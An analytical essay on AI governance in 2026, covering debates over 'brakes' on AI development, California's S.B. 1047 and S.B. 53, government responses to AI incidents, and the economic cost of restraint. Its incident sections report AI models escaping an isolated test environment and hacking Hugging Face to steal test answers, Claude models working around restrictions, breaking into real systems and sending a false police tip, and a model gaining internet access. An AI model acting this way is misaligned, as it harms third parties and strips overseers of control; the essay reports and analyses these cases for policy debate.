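Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, argues against this view without settling how likely the danger is. He distinguishes stopping AI development from being able to stop it, which he calls "building the brakes". Making advanced AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. He argues that anyone who admits humanity might need that time to survive, but rules out slowing down to get it, has in effect adopted the policy "our plan is to die" for cases where the time is needed. Within a single country, he would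 make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He thinks the developer's evidence should be at least as detailed as what regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

I think Carlsmith's argument answers the charge of speculation. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and a legislator who puts the danger at 2% can vote for brakes on AI development and hope never to use them. Knowing when to use them is harder. If the AI Security Institute's warning to Burnham about late evidence is right, a government with working brakes could still apply them too late. The argument also doesn't address the concerns of people who are afraid of the brakes themselves.

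### Institutions that move slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the real obstacle, but think the sceptics should go on to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity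 and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged whole buildings around them.

If the effects come slowly, society has time to prepare for them. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA or keeping hospitals running after a cyberattack. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they doubt plans that depend on keeping such models from people who would misuse them. They also criticise opponents of the AI industry who treat slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. They accept that slowing down can "buy valuable time", but think it becomes a mistake when people defend the status quo for its own sake,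 as some do in resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

This view is hard to combine with Cato's. If hospitals, courts and firms need years to make full use of the models they already have, then a two-year halt in frontier development would delay few benefits.

It also leaves some dangers unaddressed, because slow institutions hold back only the uses of AI that need somebody's cooperation. Someone releasing a new virus doesn't have to pass clinical trials, as a drug developer does. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them. Slow institutions may do just as little to hold back the use of AI in AI research, because a handful of companies do most of the frontier work and are eager to use their own tools. Resilience would help a country recover from a bad month of cyberattacks, but not from a permanent loss of control. The case for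 resilience is strong, but resilience works better alongside Carlsmith's brakes than as a substitute for them.

### A government that can halt AI

The free-market R Street Institute objects more to whoever would enforce a delay in AI development than to the delay itself. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in the institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), call the bill "an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech". They object to its prison sentences, open-ended pause and new department. They add that a pause would shrink the gains that Sanders's proposed wealth fund was meant to distribute, and they suspect that he mainly wants control.

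One worry about restraining AI development is that governments could abuse the system needed to enforce it. Uranium in bulk is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so governments can guard it without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, and officials would struggle to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one without looking at what people were computing. Whoever ran such a system would control something that businesses, universities and newspapers all need. A careful government could build it and then lose an election to people who used it against their opponents.

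Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shares some of this distrust but takes the technology very seriously. He accepts that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. But he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that absolute control of AI development is out of reach, so governments should aim for "a modicum of order". Under his scheme, which would keep power dispersed, the state would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers' precautions. Developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models, but taking part would be voluntary, so the most reckless developer could stay out.

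*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that banning one line of research would be "a drop in the bucket" for states that already regulate much of life and ban chemical weapons. It adds that inspectors could leave ordinary people alone because cutting-edge AI requires so many specialised chips and so much electricity. The proposed treaties would also forbid governments from building superintelligence, so no state could reserve it for itself.

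That reply is a good one for very large training runs over the next few years, but it weakens as the technology spreads. The same page acknowledges that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop, and it proposes that governments prevent this by limiting improvements to chips and research into algorithms. A law about which algorithms people may study would affect universities and published papers, which is much closer to what Thierer and Thielman fear. The reply also doesn't work for the Sanders–Casar bill, because that bill is broad. It would pause advanced development generally and ban systems for having "precursor" traits.

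Carlsmith takes the objection more seriously than most supporters of restraint do. He writes that international limits on AI tend to concentrate power, especially if they let an approved group continue safety research. He accepts that this harm could outweigh the benefit even while AI still posed a real danger. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, in whichever company or army reached superintelligence first.

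According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. The second aim makes the first harder to achieve, because inspectors can watch five developers more easily than fifty.

Officials still have power when legislators refuse to pass a law. The June export directive showed that the US government could cut off most of the world from two models without a new statute. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, recommends expiry dates and compulsory reviews for AI rules in general. A law with both might restrain officials more than leaving them to improvise.

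### Newsom's two decisions

Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024 and signed S.B. 53 in 2025. Both bills covered the same kind of AI model, but their requirements were very different.

| | S.B. 1047 | S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers it covers | Those that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for firms above $500 million in yearly revenue |
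| Before training | Write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Before release | Assess the model, and withhold it if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | The largest developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
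| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

S.B. 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a court to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That provision, which has no equivalent in S.B. 53, comes close to a power to stop one system, although the bill would not have capped or paused AI development.

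In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using it in a dangerous setting. He warned that it could curtail useful innovation, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He then asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener drew on it for S.B. 53. When Newsom signed that bill, he said it would protect communities while the industry continued to thrive.

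The complaint about innovation fits both decisions much better than his worry that a focus on the largest models would falsely reassure the public. S.B. 53 dropped nearly everything that could have delayed a release, but it kept that focus, so the worry can't explain both decisions. Politics probably helped as well, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the first bill, while Anthropic endorsed the second.

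Newsom agreed that it was wrong to wait for a disaster, and he clearly had the power to sign the bill on his desk. He rejected it because he thought it was badly designed and gave more weight to the industry's growth. More warnings of catastrophe might not have changed his mind, since he already accepted the need to act before one happened.

### What would change their minds

Carlsmith suggests that people who dismiss the danger ask themselves what would persuade them. Kapoor and colleagues come closest to answering. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and want early warning of it. They argue that most tests of this use tasks whose results a computer can check, and AI has improved very quickly at those. Their own project, CRUX, gives AI agents long, messy tasks that a computer can't check, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected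 the papers the agents wrote.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, the three would have to take rapid self-improvement much more seriously. They haven't said they would then support a pause, and calling for more resilience sooner would be just as consistent with their views.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) sets a looser condition. It welcomes politicians' turn away from existential risk towards more urgent problems, but predicts that measures to protect human safety will "become necessary" as systems approach human intelligence. It doesn't explain how to recognise that point. Ball thinks a different system of rules may suit the world after advanced AI arrives, but that nobody can yet tell whether it should be stricter or lighter.

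Writers who favor light regulation say much less about what would move governments to restraint. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argues that people have found better ways to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". After the midterms, Londoño (2026) still hoped, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members who wanted heavier regulation would choose a light approach. Koopman and Frazier's list of what AI hasn't done implies a rough test, but it would be a bad time to start designing a pause if a system had already seized critical infrastructure.

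Londoño's support for government testing raises the same difficulty. He describes the testing centre as an "early alert system", but an alert is of limited use to a government that has already decided not to act on it. He names no test result that should keep a model off the market, and he treats tighter rules after each advance as panic.

Perhaps no discovery about AI would persuade Thierer and Thielman, because a government can be dangerous even when the technology it wants to stop is dangerous too. They would need evidence about governments, such as cases in which officials held a power to halt AI, used it narrowly and gave it up on time. Officials lifted the June directive quickly, which is mildly encouraging, but they had imposed it without asking Congress.

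## How governments answered the AI incidents and warnings of 2026

The Commerce Department lifted its directive against Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026. Three weeks later OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. More incidents followed, and by mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that the industry should slow down. By December OpenAI had twice stopped some of its own training, but no American, British or European authority had imposed any restraint in response. This counts against the view that evidence of danger leads governments to restrain AI.

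### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that other developers share, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, adds that no employee had directed them and that for several days nobody at OpenAI knew.

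OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work. It shut down and encrypted the most capable model involved, an unreleased prototype. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study how AI systems misbehave, to publish their own assessment. OpenAI announced all of these steps as its own decisions.

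The American government mostly watched. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was "monitoring" the incident by 23 July. The same day, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework was part of the voluntary scheme that Trump had ordered on 2 June, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. Its 1 August deadline, mentioned in Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, was set before the intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026)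 nevertheless connects the talks with the summer's incidents. The White House refused to publish the finished framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell whether the intrusion had changed it.

A review before release would have missed much of the problem anyway. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, and the models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

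Companies organised faster than officials. On 24 July many of them signed an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. Perrigo explains that these models especially worry safety advocates because users can sometimes remove the safeguards, and the developer can hardly take back a model once people have downloaded it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson from the attack on his own company. In a statement printed in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argued that safety would come from giving every defender broad access to AI. His staff had used open models to investigate the intrusion. A legislator who wanted to act on the incident therefore heard contradictory advice on how to respond.

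### Anthropic's disclosures and OpenAI's pauses

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers download code from. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

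On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and everyday internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought the impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police, who had no say in how Anthropic tests its models, called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

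OpenAI went furthest in restraining itself. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. On 20 September it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it halted the launch of a new model, which The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) identifies as GPT-6.1 Astra.

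Training resumed on 1 October under stricter rules, which OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* the following month. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. These are serious precautions, and a regulator might well have asked for less. But no official had to approve OpenAI's decisions about when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to start again.

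### The employees' letter and Amodei's first plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter gathered 1,134 signatures, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland et al.), because society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

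A government could have granted this request without delaying any products. The White House framework, which officials discussed with the companies a week later, did not meet it, because reviewing finished models gives nobody a way to control the pace of development. The closest governments came to granting it was in late September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

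Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been pressing for stronger policy since before the break-in. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By 12 September he also wanted the companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the models at Hugging Face had behaved like a swarm, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

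His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check how it trains models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
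- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The middle step needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel to an antitrust court. Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Amodei also stressed that pacing would leave time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm that they were, and that it did not mean halting training.

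Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported the call. Support from all three was unusual because a slowdown would hold back their own companies. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, thought people were exaggerating the risks.

### Trump's refusal and the September accord

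Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. On the 13th, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said "we can put guardrails", but he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the issue a hoax in a live phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

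David Sacks, an investor who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, wrote that if the unreleased models were frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that Anthropic could slow down alone. But he also told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and antitrust law makes such an agreement between competitors risky.

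In Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, first accepted the need for "some guardrails". Two days later he said that the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would hand China the lead. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down", and complained that Republican leaders were letting members go home for the last part of September. Neither proposed anything concrete. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that several safety bills were circulating but none had enough support to pass. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that week.

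Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and Johnson met the industry's leaders at the White House. Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose training was still on hold. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Vice President JD Vance said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’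 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord resembles a weaker version of the first step of Amodei's plan, because an auditor who checks a company's controls will learn less than an evaluator who works alongside its staff. Rugaber and colleagues describe no promise that limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and they point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

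Officials followed it up. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By early December it had met the accord's signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

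### The November plan and the attack on Anthropic

Two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law that would go well beyond it. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a training run that looked too risky. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would amount to restraint, though Amodei still thinks pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

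Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" too. Some sympathetic readers were also unhappy with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Congress had not acted on the plan by early December, but it had only a few weeks left before its newly elected members took their seats, so this is weak evidence of what it will do.

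On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories wanted much more caution about AI and others wanted faster development. No government seems to have acted against Anthropic in the next two weeks, but the statement made it easier to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by then the best-known advocate of a slowdown.

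### What the law required

The table separates what companies chose to do in 2026 from what governments could make them do.

| Measure | Who decided on it | Legal penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in internal evaluations | Anthropic | None |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| White House review of models before release | Trump, by executive order | None, because taking part is voluntary |
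| The September accord | Trump and the companies | None |
| The June export directive | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export-control law, until officials lifted it |
| EU supervision of general-purpose models | EU legislators, in 2024 | Fines |

Neither of the binding measures was a response to the incidents. The Commerce Department's export directive came before them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) doubted whether export law allowed this. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the order's withdrawal, which left no general rule in place.

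On 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and ask developers to restrict or withdraw them. But legislators had set that date in 2024. The AI Act also largely exempts research on models not yet on the market, so it would have given the Commission little power over OpenAI's prototype. In Britain, the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers. By early December, Burnham's government had not given the institute a legal right to inspect or stop a model.

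Much of what the public learned in 2026 about AI systems escaping control came from companies that may not have been legally required to reveal it. California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, and a lawyer might have argued that it applied.

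### Why governments did so little

The simplest explanation is that the incidents did little visible harm. Amodei concedes in his September essay that the Hugging Face break-in is easy to dismiss because "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal". This explanation fits the historical cases, in which restrictive laws usually followed deaths or injuries with a clear cause.

Two things that happened in 2026 suggest that harm alone does not decide how officials respond. The Commerce Department issued its June directive because it feared that people could get around Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. In July, when OpenAI's models had actually hacked somebody, the White House only monitored the situation. The difference may be legal, since export law governs who receives a technology and offers little help when a model misbehaves in its maker's own tests. OpenAI had also already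 shut the prototype down. But a government willing to stretch the law in June could at least have asked for new powers in July. The break-in also brought no summit, while an essay by a chief executive helped to bring one about in 17 days.

An AI attack with many victims would be a clearer test. If the US government responded with another voluntary accord, that would show that a lack of harm was never the main obstacle to restraining advanced AI development.

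Suspicion of the companies' motives may have mattered more. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules that are supposed to control it. He says Amodei wants rules that Anthropic can afford and newer rivals can't. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Industry leaders have called for regulation that would hurt their rivals more than themselves. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Smaller companies complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the lead of Philip Morris's Marlboro brand.

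Amodei's plan is hard to read in these terms. It would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This would bind the leading company first, and Karpf (2026) thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading. But if every company has to slow down, the leader also keeps its lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion.

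He distrusts Amodei about as much as Sacks does but reaches the opposite conclusion, that society should stop entrusting the industry with so much power. Suspicion can therefore lead to strict regulation as easily as to none. Sacks sees no need for regulation because he assumes that lawsuits will keep the companies careful, since a product that enabled a damaging cyberattack would expose its maker to enormous legal claims. No such claim followed the incident at Hugging Face, at least at first. Delangue said he believed there was no malicious intent, and the two companies announced a partnership.

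If suspicion is the real obstacle, the same warning should work better when it comes from people with no commercial interest in AI. Britain offers a rough comparison. Its government turned down Sobel's bill in September, but Burnham changed his tone after his own AI Security Institute warned him. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to prove much, and even Burnham stopped short of restraint. A better test would be a public warning from Clayton, Trump's own choice for intelligence director, whom he could hardly accuse of wanting to protect Anthropic's market share. But Trump had dismissed the danger before Amodei's essay appeared, which suggests that he wasn't objecting only to the messenger. The reason he and Johnson gave most often was competition with China.

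Lack of time is a better excuse for Congress than for the president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the crowded calendar when he doubted that an AI bill would get a vote, and the election was only seven weeks away. Congress had about four and a half months between OpenAI's admission and early December. It has passed laws faster than that, but usually when a bill was nearly finished before the crisis. An administration can act much faster, as the Commerce Department did when it imposed its June directive with a letter. Trump also said repeatedly in September that he didn't want to restrain AI, so he was not simply short of time. If time was the problem in Congress, committees should take up the subject early in 2027, when the next election is almost two years away.

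The parties also disagreed, though the division was less clear than the speeches by Johnson and Jeffries suggest. Most of the safety bills that Roll Call describes had sponsors from both parties. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax, although he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Jeffries had praised a bipartisan bill that some other Democrats objected to because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The president was the most important opponent of restraint, and he will still be in office when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. He can veto whatever they pass, so a bill's failure to become law would not show whether party division had been the obstacle. The roll calls would be better evidence, because if Democratic leaders never bring a limit on development to the floor, Republican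 opposition was not what held them back in 2026.

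## What restraint would cost an economy that depends on AI

American companies are investing enormous sums in AI. If Congress limited AI development in 2027 and those companies invested less as a result, people could lose work and savings long before anyone knew whether the law had made them safer.

### Why governments depend on investors

In his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his article "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why this prospect makes governments cautious. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to build factories and hire people. A government can forbid a company to do something harmful, but it can't order the company to invest, so it has to make investing look worthwhile. When a new law makes profits look less likely, owners invest less and some workers lose their jobs. Voters blame the politicians in office,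 so politicians who see this coming avoid the law.

Investors can hurt a government by each deciding separately to stop investing. An owner who cancels a factory after a tax rise may only be protecting her savings, but the harm to the government is the same as if she had meant to punish it. Lindblom thought this gave business a "privileged position" that other groups lack. Workers, for example, have to organise to strike.

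His argument applies especially to leaders who want better public services, because they need growth to pay for them. Britain's national income is about £3 trillion a year, and taxes take a little over a third of it. A 1% fall in income would cost the Treasury roughly £11 billion a year, which Andy Burnham's government would have to cover through cuts, borrowing or higher taxes. In September 2025, under his predecessor, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, much of it in AI. They could build elsewhere if he restrained AI development.

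David Vogel, who studies business and government, objected that companies lose more often than Lindblom's argument implies. In the early 1970s Congress passed strict laws on air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products despite industry opposition. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) Vogel argued that business has less influence when the economy is doing well, because voters take prosperity for granted. This suggests that most industries are easier to restrain in good economic times, but that applies less to AI if AI is a large part of why the economy is doing well.

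### The market fall of 5 November 2026

Two days after the midterms, investors gave politicians an example of what Lindblom described. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%. It was the worst day for both since April 2025, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). NPR put the loss at more than $2 trillion. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put it at roughly $3 trillion, using prices from before the market closed.

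Investors mostly blamed politics. David Busch of the investment firm Trajan Wealth told NPR that people feared both more AI regulation and a pushback against data centres. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) also linked the fall to fears that Democratic control of Congress would slow construction. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) points out that investors had questioned the prices of AI shares before the vote, and that no new restriction took effect that day. The market had also risen 1.6% on 4 November, when the broad result was already clear. The S&P 500 lost a little under 3% over the two days.

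| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 at the close | What moved investors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,688.62 | Hope that divided government would mean steadier policy |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | Fear of limits on data centres, and doubts about AI share prices |
| 11 November | 7,619.38 | Strong results from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | Worries that the AI boom might be over |
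| 2 December | 7,401.26 | A move out of technology shares into health care and other sectors |

By 11 November the index had regained about four-fifths of the fall, going by the closing level in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026). AP's *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026) attributed the rebound to a recovery in AI shares. The index then fell for six days in a row, to below its 5 November level, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On 2 December it was less than 1% above that level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). AI shares can evidently fall a long way without legislation, so it is hard to say how much of the November loss was a reaction to restraint.

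The market reached its record high in October, after OpenAI's second pause and the company heads' calls for a slowdown. Investors apparently saw little threat to profits in either, perhaps because they expected neither to last. They became alarmed only after voters elected people with the legal power to block construction.

Within hours, Donald Trump wrote that the market had crashed because Democrats "had a big Tuesday", and he told Americans that their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many hold through their employers, had fallen as a result. EconoTimes also covered an interview that day in which one commentator predicted a further 25% drop unless Democrats made clear that they weren't opposed to AI. Lindblom expected politicians to anticipate this kind of blame, and in this case it came before there was any law to object to. It didn't deter every Democrat, since some were still considering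 requiring federal permission for AI training in mid-November.

### Growth, pensions and taxes

The best-known estimate of AI's importance to the American economy comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at only 0.1% a year.

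The figure includes equipment and software that have nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't account for the many chips that were imported, which add nothing to American output. Furman himself thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries might have grown faster. The economy was also much stronger by the third quarter of 2026. NPR reported the government's first estimate of growth as 3.4% a year, and Axios reported in November that officials had revised it to 4.3%, partly because of investment in AI. A halt would certainly hurt, but the rest of the economy would probably keep growing.

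Ordinary savers share the risk. NPR notes that Americans own AI companies through their 401(k)s and pension funds, often without having chosen to. The seven largest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so a pension that tracks the index has about a third of its money in them. According to Mollman, those seven lost roughly $1 trillion in combined value on 5 November. States and cities are also exposed, because they promise many retired teachers and police officers a fixed pension and must use taxes to cover any shortfall in the fund.

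Tax revenue can fall much faster than the economy does. California relies heavily on income tax from a small number of rich people, many of whom are paid partly in shares. When the dot-com boom ended, the state's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in a single year, although its economy hardly shrank. Governor Gray Davis faced an enormous deficit, and voters recalled him in October 2003. They were also angry about an electricity crisis and a higher car tax. Still, any governor thinking of restraining AI has reason to worry, because the crash in technology shares contributed to Davis's removal even though he hadn't caused it.

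### What the industry's money bought

AI companies also try to influence governments deliberately. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the *Financial Times*. The two companies spent a combined record of $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that AI companies'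 spending jumped that quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and stricter rules became more likely.

Much larger sums went into the elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, their executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry. Many of these groups are super PACs, which may raise and spend as much as they like if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by election day.

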